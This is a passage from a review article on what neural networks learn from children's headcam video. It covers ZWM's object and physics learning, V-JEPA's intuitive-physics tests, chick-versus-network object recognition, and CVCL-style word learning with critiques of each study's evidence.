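BabyZWM's most impressive result is for motion. When every system was given only two frames, it did about as well as systems trained on correct answers for the same task. One of those systems, CoTracker3, rises from 58.0% to 74.5% when it can use the whole video. The depth test has only 103 pairs of points, so the two sizes of BabyZWM differ by about five pairs. BabyZWM also had two camera views, whereas most of the specialised depth models had one, and the specialised model that used both views made no mistakes.

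Object outlines provide weaker evidence for the new method. The overlap score divides the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the total area they cover. On this measure, DINOv3 trained on the same children's video scored nearly the same as BabyZWM, and it scored 0.519 with sharper images. More than one training method can therefore use children's video to teach a network much of what it needs to separate objects.

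The physics test consists of 100 pairs of photographs of a hand and one or two objects on a table. In some pairs, the object moves as one piece. In others, it pushes a second object or leaves a separate one undisturbed, and in the rest, an object loses its support or rides on another. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. This is lenient, particularly because the score covers the whole image, so a network could gain something by predicting only the hand's movement. Aw and colleagues therefore also measured the motion of the handled object alone. On a scale from 0 for no predicted change to 1 for the true outcome, the larger BabyZWM averaged 0.85. It did best on objects moving as one piece (0.93) and less well on the two kinds of support (0.79 and 0.74). After training on BabyView, V-JEPA2 was correct on only 37% of the pairs, so its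 predictions were usually closer to the starting picture.

A further experiment used only 132 hours of video from one child, aged 9 to 30 months, which is about 13 days of waking life. The model performed similarly on most tasks, even when it was trained on each clip only once, in order of the child's age, with shuffling limited to periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. One household therefore seems to provide enough examples of things moving, although the results for 7,000 hours show that more varied video still helped.

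### Which parts of the design matter

Aw and colleagues tested the effects of the training and the questioning procedure separately. When they read the smaller BabyZWM by matching embeddings, as with DINOv3, it followed 52.6% of points instead of 61.6%, and its depth score fell from 94.2% to 87.2%. When they kept the questioning procedure but hid 90% of both frames during training, the depth score fell to 71.8%. Hiding 45% of both frames produced even worse outlines, with an overlap of 0.213. The uneven masking therefore improves what the network learns, and the questioning procedure makes more of it usable.

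The abilities appeared at different points in training. The smaller BabyZWM reached 80% of its eventual gain in depth after 4.6% of training, in physical interactions after 8.7%, in motion after 17.4% and in outlines after 69.8%. A full run corresponds to about 95 days of waking life, so depth reached that level after around four days and outlines after 66. Depth scores rose first because the depth test is easier, since the model only has to pick which of two points is farther away. The model calculates depth from motion, so it cannot really learn depth first, and the order of these results should not be read as a developmental sequence. Aw and colleagues give a similar warning and note that nobody yet has matching tests for infants and models.

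They also compared the network with human and monkey brain recordings by fitting a regression that predicts brain responses to photographs from the network's internal activity. Early layers best matched early visual areas, and later layers matched later areas. BabyZWM also came to match the early areas sooner in training. But all the models they tested showed the same correspondence between layers and areas, and the scores for higher visual areas were close, at 0.97 and 1.01 for the two BabyZWMs and 0.96 for V-JEPA2 trained on BabyView. The comparison gives little reason to prefer one account of how children learn over another.

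### Learning physics by predicting features

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA2, did much better on physics when it learned from internet video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested it much as psychologists test infants, with pairs of videos that were identical except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network predicted the embedding of the coming frames from the earlier ones, and the researchers calculated its "surprise" as the distance between prediction and reality:

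$$S=\big\lVert p\big(f(V_{\text{past}})\big)-\bar f(V_{\text{future}})\big\rVert_1$$

where *f* and *f̄* are two versions of the encoder and *p* is the part that predicts. The network passes if the impossible video has the higher *S*.

It passed on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys tests, but on only 66% and 62% in two other sets, where guessing would give 50%. It did well on objects that vanish or change shape, but no better than an untrained network on solidity and collisions. A version trained on 128 hours of instructional videos still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys, and Garrido and colleagues concluded that core knowledge need not be hardwired. That is fewer hours than ZWM's single child supplied, but the network went through them about 2,000 times during training, the equivalent of 30 years of video.

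Their experiments left open whether video from a child's own view would work as well. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys2, a harder successor with natural-looking obstructions, changing shadows and moving cameras. It scored 50%, which is chance. The model trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored only 54%, and a V-JEPA2 trained on over 1.7 million hours scored 52%, while people scored 96%. Because every model scored near chance, the results don't show whether children's video is worse than other video. They do cast doubt on how much physics the earlier models had learned, since the 128-hour model had passed the easier test.

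Garrido and colleagues attributed V-JEPA's success to predicting features, because a model that predicted pixels did little better than chance in their tests. But ZWM, which also predicts pixels, far outperformed V-JEPA2 on children's video, although those tests needed no memory. Predicting features is evidently not the only way to learn some physics from video. The network's input and the parts it has to fill in also matter.

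### Chicks and networks with the same visual experience

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with an infant. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes chicks as the strongest evidence that shape perception is innate, since they recognise shapes soon after hatching, even if they have only ever seen one object. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined this claim with data from 35 chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a box where screens showed one virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and stay near it. In the second week, the screens showed the familiar object beside a new one, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which the chicks had never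 seen. The chicks still tended to stay near the familiar object, even when the new view of it looked less like the old views than the other object did.

The researchers then built a virtual copy of the box, recorded 10,000 images from a simulated animal moving around in it, and trained networks on those images alone. Networks trained with five self-supervised methods told the two objects apart from new viewpoints 68.5% to 82.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So seeing a single object from a moving body can be enough to learn to recognise it from other angles.

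Two details limit what this result can show about innateness. First, the scores come from linear probes trained on labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels, though scores stayed above chance when the probe was trained on only one range of viewpoints, which is closer to the chicks' situation. Second, the networks had useful structure from the start, because they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Before training, a 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network 76.1%. The best training method raised the 10-layer network's score by 28.8 points and the 34-layer network's by only 4.2. Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other, so success on the task does not show how much a chick relies on each.

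Other chick experiments show that experience matters to the animals too. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a single object learned to recognise it if it had ordinary surfaces, but not if it was a line drawing. If chicks had an innate grasp of shape that needed no suitable input, they should have learned to recognise both.

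### What remains of the nativist argument

Video from one child was enough for ZWM to learn that objects hold together and push one another, even though its designers gave it no list of objects or physical laws. This is good evidence against the nativist claim that a child's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to teach a learner about objects.

The network learned which pixels move together, but it was people who already had the concept of an object who chose to ask about that. Finding an object by moving one part and seeing what moves with it is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, and the images used to score the outlines come from SpelkeBench, which defines objects as distinct, bounded physical things. Aw and colleagues accept much of this point. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the network's structure, learning rule and questioning procedures are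 innate, and experience supplies the content. They suggest that evolution could have wired such procedures into the brain, since they are short, or that children might learn them. They also argue that any test of a network needs instructions, including the matching of embeddings. That is fair, and the fairly good results from matching show that the information can be found without their special procedures. But an innate routine for finding things that move together is already a substantial part of an object concept, so their account is more nativist than the word "learned" suggests.

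Another difficulty is that BabyView starts at about five months and the single-child recordings at nine, whereas infants passed the moving-rod test at four months. Newborns and chicks pass versions of it too. The video also comes from children who were already turning towards objects and handling them. It shows that older infants' experience contains enough information, but not how newborns manage without that experience. The model's mistakes might help to decide whether it learns as infants do, but nobody has checked whether it shares their peculiar failures, such as the one with the duck and the shoe.

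The ZWM tests do not cover object permanence, the understanding that hidden things continue to exist. The model receives two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory beyond them. Aw and colleagues left permanence out because a failure might reflect poor memory rather than a poor grasp of physics, but this left continuity, one of Spelke's three principles, largely untested. They tested the effect of weight in only 12 scenes and gave no numerical score. The predictions looked right, with heavy objects knocking light ones away and light ones stopping against heavy ones. V-JEPA did learn something about permanence from internet video. When Su and colleagues trained it on children's video, it performed at chance.

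## Linking words to things from a single child's recordings

Networks trained on headcam video can separate solid objects and sort many of them into rough groups, but a child also has to learn which word goes with which group. This is Quine's puzzle about the cat, which philosophers and psychologists call the problem of reference. Everyday speech makes it harder, because when a father asks "Where's the ball?", the ball may not be in view. Vong and colleagues cite studies in which infants of six to nine months already connect some words to what they see, and toddlers of 18 to 24 months understand about 300 words on average, mostly nouns.

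Cross-situational learning deals with the ambiguity by combining evidence from many occasions. Traditional computer models counted how often each word occurred with each object, representing objects as ready-made symbols. This assumes the child has already divided the scene into objects and recognised that a ball in the bath is the same kind of thing as a ball in the garden, whereas a network that learns from video is not given these symbols.

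### How the network learns words

Vong and colleagues trained a network called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning) on the 61 transcribed hours of child S's recordings. Its image encoder had already learned from S's video, without using words. The researchers froze this encoder except for a last layer, which converts its output into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Each word also has an embedding of 512 numbers, and an utterance's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings. The average ignores word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same embedding.

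At each training step, the program takes a batch of eight utterances and, for each one, randomly picks one of the frames that accompanied it. It then adjusts the word embeddings and the last image layer to reduce the contrastive loss given earlier, with *τ* set to 0.07.

Here is a batch of three pairs with invented cosine similarities:

| Frame | "get the ball" | "the cat's asleep" | "up the stairs" |
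|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Stairs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The network has not yet learned "cat", because the cat frame is as similar to "get the ball" as it is to its own utterance. Dividing the three similarities in that row by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives 17.4, 17.4 and 4.2, so the correct utterance's share is 17.4 out of 39.0, or 45%. The correct utterance's share is 77% for the ball frame and 92% for the stairs frame. The same calculation down the columns gives three more shares. The loss for the whole batch is the average negative logarithm of all six shares, which is 0.33, compared with 1.10 for a network that gives every pair the same similarity. If training raises the similarity of the cat pair to 0.30 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 0.20.

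Over thousands of batches, this amounts to a gradual form of cross-situational learning. "The" occurs with every sort of picture, so the updates to its embedding largely cancel out, while the embedding of "cat" moves towards those of cat pictures. An utterance about an absent cat moves the embedding in the wrong direction, but such errors have little effect if their directions vary.

Consistent errors are more damaging. The adults around S mostly said "hand" when he was playing with sand, so the network linked "hand" to sand. A child might have avoided this mistake by following a parent's gesture or gaze, and some theories of word learning treat such social cues as central. CVCL receives none of them directly. Vong and colleagues accept that social cues may improve learning, but argue that their network made real progress without them.

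### Familiar things in the child's own surroundings

The main test was a forced choice among four frames from S's own video. Its 22 categories included objects such as *ball* and *crib*, places such as *kitchen*, and surfaces such as *floor*. CVCL chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Vong and colleagues ran the same test on several other systems to find out where this success came from, and gave all of them a second test with photographs of single objects on a white background.

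| System | S's own video, 22 categories | Isolated objects, 64 categories |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with a random, untrained image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled images | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Shuffling the pairs kept every frame and utterance in the training data but broke the link between them, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The network had therefore learned from what was in view when people spoke. The results with the random image encoder show how much word learning depends on earlier visual training, although even that version partly learned "sand" and "car", perhaps from colour and texture. Other changes mattered less, with accuracy at 58.9% for a language encoder that reads words in order and 58.3% when the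 image encoder was trained from scratch.

To compare everyday speech with direct teaching, the researchers trained linear probes on different numbers of labelled frames. A probe trained on 1% of the labels scored 65.9%, slightly above CVCL. From the number of examples behind each score, they estimated that one labelled frame is as useful as at least seven natural uses of a word. But many of the words needed only ten to a hundred natural examples, which is not many for a toddler.

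CVCL was more accurate on categories whose members look alike. It did well on *car* and *crib*, whose images form tight clusters, and poorly on *toy*, which covers things that look nothing alike. But a single word's embedding could still match several clusters. "Stairs" matched both the wooden stairs indoors and a blue set outside, and "puzzle" matched both alphabet puzzles and animal puzzles. These subgroups emerged from training, whereas some psychological theories have built them into concepts by hand.

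Vong and colleagues also checked whether the network's words and images had a similar structure. If *car* is closer to *road* than to *ball* in the images, the same should hold for the words. They averaged the embeddings of 100 frames for each category, then calculated the similarity between every pair of categories, both for these averages and for the word embeddings. The two sets of similarities had a modest correlation of 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Neither the shuffled nor the random version of the network showed this relationship. Because both sets of similarities come from the network, the correlation doesn't show that people would judge the same things to be alike.

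### Unfamiliar objects on a white background

The 22-category test is a weak test of concepts because its training and test frames came from the same videos. S had one crib, so a network could recognize it in these frames by the bars, the blanket or the wall behind it. The white-background photographs also test whether the network can extend a word to new objects without the familiar room as a cue.

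CVCL scored only 34.7% on this test. It got more than half the trials right for 16 of the 64 words and did better than chance on another 42. The results also varied greatly from one photograph to another. Vong and colleagues show how often the network chose each of several correct photographs for "butterfly", "bucket", "button" and "spoon". Each word had photographs that the network usually recognised, but three of the four also had one that it never chose. The network had apparently learned what some spoons look like, for example, but not a category that covers spoons in general.

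CLIP's lead is also far larger on the white-background images, at 65 points compared with five on S's video. Lake told Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise meaningfully. The result on S's video supports him, but the white-background result suggests that CLIP's additional data helped a great deal. CLIP's score of 66.7% on S's video is a poor guide to the best possible score, because some frames fit several labels. For example, a frame labelled "floor" may also contain a table and a toy.

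However, the white-background test is not entirely fair to CVCL, because CLIP learned from pictures of this type, while S never saw a kayak on a white background. S's recordings also contain only three uses of "kayak", "pizza" and "tricycle", compared with 481 of "ball". The linear probe reached 90.7% using labelled pictures of the same type, so the child-trained image encoder does retain much of the information needed to tell these objects apart. CVCL's low score therefore comes largely from the link between words and images.

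### The same method with three children

A result from one child might depend on something peculiar to that child's home. S was also diagnosed with autism at age three, after the recordings ended, although Vong and Lake cite research that found only limited differences in how caregivers speak to autistic and typically developing toddlers. They repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using a separate network for each. The image encoder was now a vision transformer, again trained only on that child's video.

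Vong and Lake first checked whether automatic transcripts were good enough. The software sometimes produced repeated phrases that no one had said, which they filtered out. It was also poor at telling speakers apart, so the training text included the children's own speech. With automatic transcripts of the videos previously transcribed by hand, accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 61.6% for the original model. The image encoder had also changed, so the transcripts may not explain the whole difference. Vong and Lake suggest that timing errors did little harm because a child's view changes slowly.

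These networks still learned from text, not sound. Vong and Lake name raw speech as a natural next step and consider it increasingly feasible.

Another network, trained only on videos of S that supplied none of the test frames, scored 57.1%, so the original result did not depend on linking words to frames from the same recordings. Training on all of S's transcribed speech, about 3.5 times as much as in the original experiment, raised accuracy only to 63.2%.

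To compare the children, the researchers built new tests with 41 categories that all three had encountered, such as *banana*, *knee* and *pillow*. They used CLIP to find candidate frames and checked them by hand, a process that probably favours clear views. They also used CLIP to count the training pairs in which the utterance fitted the picture well. Vong and Lake also report the amount of training speech.

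| | Child S | Child A | Child Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances used for training | 122,571 | 72,810 | 71,101 |
| Pairs in which words and picture fit well | 9,320 (7.6%) | 3,223 (4.4%) | 3,514 (4.9%) |
| Accuracy on the child's own video, 41 categories | 51% | 43% | 49% |
| Accuracy on isolated objects, 60 categories | 36–37% | 30% | 28% |

All three networks learned words. Each did better than chance on the other children's video, though worse than on its own child's. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one unusual household.

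It is less clear why the results differ between the children. Vong and Lake attribute the differences mainly to the number of well-matched pairs. They noticed that A's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view, while S's videos mostly showed play with one parent. The order of the children's scores fits this explanation, but the gaps between the scores don't fit it well. S had nearly three times as many well-matched pairs as Y and scored only two points higher, while Y had about 9% more than A and scored six points higher. Each child's test also used different frames, which may not have been equally hard.

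A network's success at linking words to things in a child's own surroundings is weak evidence that it can extend the words outside those surroundings. The network trained on Y's recordings did nearly as well as S's on familiar video but scored only three points above chance on isolated objects, below even the one trained on A's. Training on more of S's speech hardly helped with isolated objects, where scores were 36–37%, close to the 34.7% in the original experiment, which used a slightly different set of words.

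Vong and Lake also replaced the averaged word embeddings with a small transformer, which takes word order into account, and trained one version to predict the next word as well. Neither change consistently improved accuracy. But the test presents one word at a time and doesn't measure whether a network can tell who chased whom, so sentence structure may still be useful for learning words.

### Visual categories without words

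CVCL's image encoder can distinguish things that CVCL cannot name, so it may also distinguish things that nobody named. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, looked for such categories in CVCL's individual units, each of which produces one of the intermediate numbers in the calculation of an embedding. They showed the network a set of pictures and recorded how strongly each unit responded. They then used CLIP to choose, from a list of 30,427 words, the label that best matched each unit's pattern of responses. One unit received the label "rug", a word absent from CVCL's training vocabulary.

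Ke and colleagues then repeated the four-picture test on isolated objects, using the units in place of CVCL's word embeddings. To find the rug, they chose the picture that most strongly activated the "rug" unit. Accuracy was 76.8% for words that were not in CVCL's training data and 79.5% for words that were. On the latter, CVCL's own word embeddings gave 36.2%. An image encoder trained on S's video without any words did about equally well, at 78.0% and 77.5%. This is expected, because CVCL's image encoder was frozen before word learning began and could hardly have acquired its categories from words.

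These results are consistent with learning visual categories first and their names later, as infants seem to do. But they depend heavily on CLIP, which chose the best unit for each word out of a great many, partly by using pictures from the same collection as the test. CLIP found units for slightly under half of the 200 categories, and even in an untrained network it found units for about 28%. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some labels were spurious. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on 135 categories that CVCL had no words for and obtained a much lower accuracy of 53.1%, perhaps partly because they included harder categories. The encoder clearly holds visual information that CVCL cannot name, but a learner would have to find it without CLIP's help.

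Ke and colleagues also found that CVCL's early layers, which respond to things like colour and texture, resemble those of networks trained on internet photographs, while its deepest layers differ considerably and contain fewer units for objects and scenes. Some of CVCL's units matched words it had not heard. People learn these words at an average age of 6.8 years, compared with 5.0 for the words it had heard. The researchers suggest that the network has a basis for learning these words later. A simpler explanation for the age difference is that parents seldom say late-learned words to babies, so the words CVCL never heard were bound to be mostly late ones.

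### Adding objects, time and motion

CVCL pairs each utterance with a single still frame, which may not show what the speaker mentioned. Silva and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with BabyMind, which takes several frames from around an utterance, cuts out regions that may be objects, and follows them from frame to frame. Training then links the utterance to whichever object fits it best, or to none. On 15 non-overlapping categories from S's video, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. It rose most for words for small or partly hidden things, such as "basket" (from 29% to 42%) and "foot" (from 26% to 39%), but fell from 86% to 75% for "ball". The gain on isolated objects was only about one point.

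Silva and colleagues conclude that having objects before words helps. But the gain is small and comes from a single training run of each network. It also depends on outside data, because the regions came from a segmentation model trained on other images. ZWM can find object outlines after training on children's video alone, so it might allow a fairer test of the same idea.

CVCL also differs from a child in that it goes through the same shuffled recordings hundreds of times. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), a team that includes Brenden Lake and Mengye Ren trained a network called BabyCL on SAYCam in a single pass, in the order events happened. BabyCL stores some earlier frames and utterances and mixes them with new ones, so it still sees some material more than once. With the same amount of training, it did better on the word test than other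 methods that learn in order, and it came much closer than they did to matching a network trained on shuffled data. Shuffling and hundreds of repetitions therefore seem to help, but they are not essential.

Still frames also make it hard to learn words for actions. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) therefore trained an encoder on short clips of S's video, using masked prediction. This method usually hides a random 90% of each clip. The paper instead imitated the blind spot, the small area in each eye where the optic nerve leaves and no light is detected. The brain fills in this gap without our noticing. The main version hid the two blind spots and everything outside the central 60 degrees of view, about 53% of the picture.

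In the word test, the usual random masking scored 0.73 percentage points higher than the fixed mask, and an encoder trained on still images scored 3.6 points higher than the video encoders. So a fixed mask works about as well as a random one, but the blind spots contributed little. When the researchers hid only the blind spots, about 6% of the picture, the encoder became much worse at recognising objects. Most of the benefit came from hiding the edges of the picture. This is less realistic, because people see poorly at the edges of their vision but are not blind there.

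The video encoders were much better at recognising motion than encoders trained on still images. In a test with toys that turned or moved in different directions, a linear probe identified the motion 58.5% of the time with blind-spot masking and 60.4% with random masking, compared with about 30% for the still-image encoders. But this ability could not help with words, because Shi and colleagues trained the link to language on still frames, each repeated 16 times to make a clip.

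All these experiments test mainly concrete nouns. Vong and Lake reply that such nouns are common in the recordings and easy to test, while other words are hard to test fairly with headcam video. Parents often say "run" or "jump" while the child wearing the camera is doing it, so the matching frames are mostly blurred, and a network could pass a test of those verbs by detecting the blur.

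## What limits word learning when the data grow

Training on 3.5 times as much of child S's speech barely improved word learning. The network may have needed speech from more families, a better image encoder, or more moments when the words matched what was in view. In October 2026, Frank and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children, about 40 times as much as in the original CVCL experiment.

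### The same word learning with different image encoders

The researchers paired each utterance with the frame nearest its midpoint, which gave 1.69 million pairs. A frozen image encoder represented each frame as 16 embeddings, one for each cell of a four-by-four grid. As in CVCL, the network learned only the word embeddings and a single layer that linked them to the images. It compared each utterance with the best-matching cell of the frame, so "cup" could match the part of the picture that contained the cup rather than the whole kitchen, but this made only a small difference.

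All the word learning came from children's recordings, while the vision came from one of six encoders. Three were off-the-shelf DINOv3 encoders with 22, 86 and 304 million weights. The other three had the same designs but were trained only on BabyView frames. The main test was a four-way forced choice among stock photographs of 60 common objects on white backgrounds. CVCL scored 34.7% on a similar test.

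With the largest off-the-shelf encoder, the network chose correctly 81.6% of the time. With the BabyView encoders, it scored far lower at every amount of data, though above chance when it had enough. This is consistent with what Vong and Lake had found using SAYCam.

The test photographs might have suited encoders trained on internet pictures, so Frank and colleagues built a second test from BabyView, with 82 object categories. They took the frames from videos they had left out of the word learning, in which the families mostly spoke languages other than English. The off-the-shelf encoders still did clearly better than the BabyView encoders, even though the BabyView encoders' visual training had included frames from those videos.

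The BabyView encoders can tell the test objects apart, such as a ball from a cup. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all the photographs in each category, then checked whether each photograph was closer to its own category's average than to the averages of three other categories. All six encoders passed almost perfectly, though the test is easy because each photograph shows only the object and contributes to its own category's average.

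Learning the word "ball" is harder because in many of the frames that accompany the word, the ball is small, half covered by a hand or missing, while rugs, hands and other toys keep appearing. An embedding that depends more on the room than on the kind of object may be good enough to sort clean photographs but a poor basis for learning words. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

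The 81.6% result shows that a few months' worth of everyday speech can be enough for a learner to name common objects if it already has good visual categories. The result leaves open whether a child's experience is enough to learn those categories too, because the successful encoder learned them from images that people had taken and curated.

When Frank and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed, a network trained on data from one or a few children did about as well as one trained on data from many, so the amount of data mattered much more than its diversity. But they ran this comparison only with the largest off-the-shelf encoder, which had already learned from a great variety of scenes. An encoder trained from scratch on the recordings might still benefit from seeing more homes.

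### How often words match what is in view

An utterance is referentially aligned when it refers to something visible at that moment. "There's your green chair" is aligned if the chair is in view, and "Let's go to the park" normally isn't. Frank and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the alignment of every pair from 0 to 100 and counted scores of 50 or more as aligned. About 10% of pairs qualified. Most of these named the object, and the rest typically drew attention to it with words like "look at that".

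Two people checked a sample of 1,500 pairs, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. They agreed with 88% of Gemini's "aligned" labels, and Gemini had found 84% of the pairs they considered aligned. From this check, the researchers estimate that about 16% of the whole collection is actually aligned, so the pairs Gemini rejected must still include many useful ones.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, reached a similar figure by another method. They used CLIP to measure how well each utterance in BabyView videos from 19 English-speaking families matched the frames recorded as it was spoken. On average, 12.64% of adults' utterances were highly aligned, and the share ranged from about 8% to 16% across families.

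Tan and colleagues validated the CLIP scores by asking 80 adults to match utterances to frames, with four options each. People did better on pairs with higher scores, but at the threshold for "highly aligned" they were right only about half the time, so the standard is fairly loose. CLIP also gave a high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in sight. However, it missed some pairs that people could match, and the analysis did not count objects that came into view a few seconds later. The estimates of 10% to 16% are therefore approximate, but both methods indicate that most of what infants hear is not about something they can see.

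Longer utterances and those with more concrete words were more likely to match the picture, and adults' speech matched it somewhat better than the child's own. Even so, Frank and colleagues found that removing the child's speech from the training data did no more harm than removing the same number of utterances at random.

The aligned pairs contain most of the information about object names. When the researchers trained the network with the best encoder on only those pairs (about 172,000, a tenth of the data), accuracy rose from 81.6% to 88.8%. Filtering also helped the BabyView encoders. Removing the aligned pairs from the full collection sharply reduced accuracy, but removing the same number of unaligned pairs, with similar lengths and equally common nouns, improved it slightly. The loss was therefore not due to having less data or fewer mentions of the nouns.

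A child could not filter the data this way, because the filtering depended on Gemini having already learned what the words meant and what the objects looked like. The experiment shows where the useful evidence is, but not how a learner could find it. Letting the network look for the referent in frames up to five seconds before or after the utterance, and choose the best match, helped only a little, mainly with the off-the-shelf encoders.

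### Weak vision and mismatched speech together

In the May 2026 EgoBabyVLM study, Lin and colleagues trained an image encoder, a text encoder and the link between them on each of four collections, with roughly equal numbers of frames and utterances. The trained networks contained no off-the-shelf encoders. To measure alignment, the study compared the CLIP scores of real pairs with those of randomly shuffled pairs. The alignment score is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

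The table shows results for a contrastive network. The word test covers common and rare nouns and adjectives from the network's training vocabulary, and chance performance is 50%. The object-recognition scores are the ones given earlier, from the image encoders before word learning.

| Training data | Alignment | Object recognition | Word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 51 | 53.4% |
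| Adults' headcam video | 0.017 | 53 | 50.2% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 55 | 60.6% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66 | 68.8% |

The network trained on BabyView scored close to chance. This looks worse than the results with Frank and colleagues' BabyView encoders, but Lin and colleagues had only 863 hours of video, and their test included many rarer words. They attribute the low score mainly to poor alignment. The results with instructional video support this, because object recognition was only slightly better than with BabyView, but the word test score was clearly better.

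One experiment tested the effect of image-caption alignment directly by giving increasing shares of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive network's overall score, which also includes grammar, was 66.5% with the correct captions, 64.6% with half of them shuffled, and 61.2% with three quarters shuffled. It fell to chance only with all of them shuffled.

This shows that alignment matters, but also that a contrastive network can learn despite many random errors. The network learned much more from a collection with a quarter of its captions right than from BabyView, where alignment is only modestly lower, at 10% to 16%. The collection's photographs are also clearer, and its captions are on average twice as long as BabyView's utterances. Mismatches in home recordings are also less random, as with "hand" and sand in child S's recordings. Poor alignment is probably most harmful when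 the encoder is also weak and the same distracting objects keep appearing.

Lin and colleagues also trained a network that learns by generating captions, and it was much more sensitive to errors. Its overall score fell from 61.9% with the correct captions to 50.9%, or about chance, when three quarters of them were shuffled.

### Letting a word refer to nothing

In *GAVAGAI*, Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026) tried to make a captioning network less sensitive to mismatched speech. The name comes from Quine's example of a linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Ordinary captioning trains the network only to predict the next word, not to identify which part of the picture a word refers to. GAVAGAI adds this training by solving a small assignment problem for each scene.

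The program first removes words such as "the", then divides the picture into 12 regions. It can assign each remaining word to a region or to an extra option called NOTHING. It may also split a word between several options, as long as the shares add up to one. The program looks for the shares *P* that solve

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon H(P)\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j P_{ij}=1\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i P_{ij}\le b_j$$

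*C* is the penalty for assigning word *i* to option *j*. For a region, the penalty is low when the embeddings of the word and the region are similar. *H* is the entropy of the shares, and *ε* controls how strongly this term spreads them out. *b* limits how much each region can receive from all the words together, but NOTHING has no limit.

In an example from Pal and colleagues, a parent says "oh look, are you hungry, there's the ball". The program assigns 88% of "ball" to the region with the ball and 95% of "hungry" to NOTHING. Training then adjusts the embeddings to reduce the total assignment cost, which brings "ball" closer to pictures of balls. A penalty discourages assigning nearly everything to NOTHING. The program also keeps a running count of how often each word goes with each kind of region, corrects it for how common each one is, and uses it to adjust the costs in later scenes.

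The researchers trained four versions of the network on 64.5 hours of child S's recordings. They estimate that 74% of the content words in these recordings name nothing visible. The overlap score, also used in the ZWM tests, measures how accurately the network located the named object.

| Version | Four-way word test | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 32.4% | 0.18 |
| Every word must go to a region | 28.1% | 0.14 |
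| NOTHING allowed | 41.5% | 0.29 |
| NOTHING allowed and regions limited | 48.7% | 0.38 |

The network did worse when it had to match every word to a region. If it has to match "hungry" and "come" to a region, it tends to pick things that are nearly always in view, such as hands and the floor. Letting it match a word to NOTHING prevented much of this, and the limits helped further.

Pal and colleagues describe the limits as a form of mutual exclusivity, the tendency of toddlers to give a new word to an object they cannot yet name. But the limit for a typical region is 1.2 times the average number of content words in a scene, so one region could usually receive every word. The limits mainly restrict regions that appear very often, because the formula gives those a lower limit. When every region had the same limit, accuracy was only 43.1%, barely above the version with no limits. The network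 apparently learned to discount the background more than to give each object one name.

GAVAGAI also depends on data from outside the home, because its image encoder started from DINOv2's internet-trained weights and DINOv2 supplied the image regions. CVCL scored 61.6% without such help, but on a different set of frames, so its score and GAVAGAI's are not directly comparable. Still, contrastive training seems to cope fairly well with irrelevant speech, even without a NOTHING option. In simulated scenes where 80% of the words named nothing, the full method found the right object among 60 only 7.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% for captioning alone. The method clearly improves captioning networks, but it still needs good vision.

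### The vocabulary that results

With the largest off-the-shelf encoder, Frank and colleagues' network placed words from the same category closer together than chance would predict for nine of ten categories. The categories came from the CDI, a vocabulary checklist for parents. The researchers left out nouns whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values, so this result describes the words the network learned best.

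The network's similarities between nouns correlated at 0.31 with adults' judgments of how related the words are. Word2vec, a simple language model trained on the same utterances without pictures, reached 0.45. Which words people use together is thus a better guide to adults' judgments than what the network learned from the pictures, but the network's similarities still predicted the judgments after the researchers controlled for word2vec's. Training only on the aligned pairs made the network better at naming objects but gave a lower correlation than training on everything, so talk about absent things can still be informative about which things belong together.

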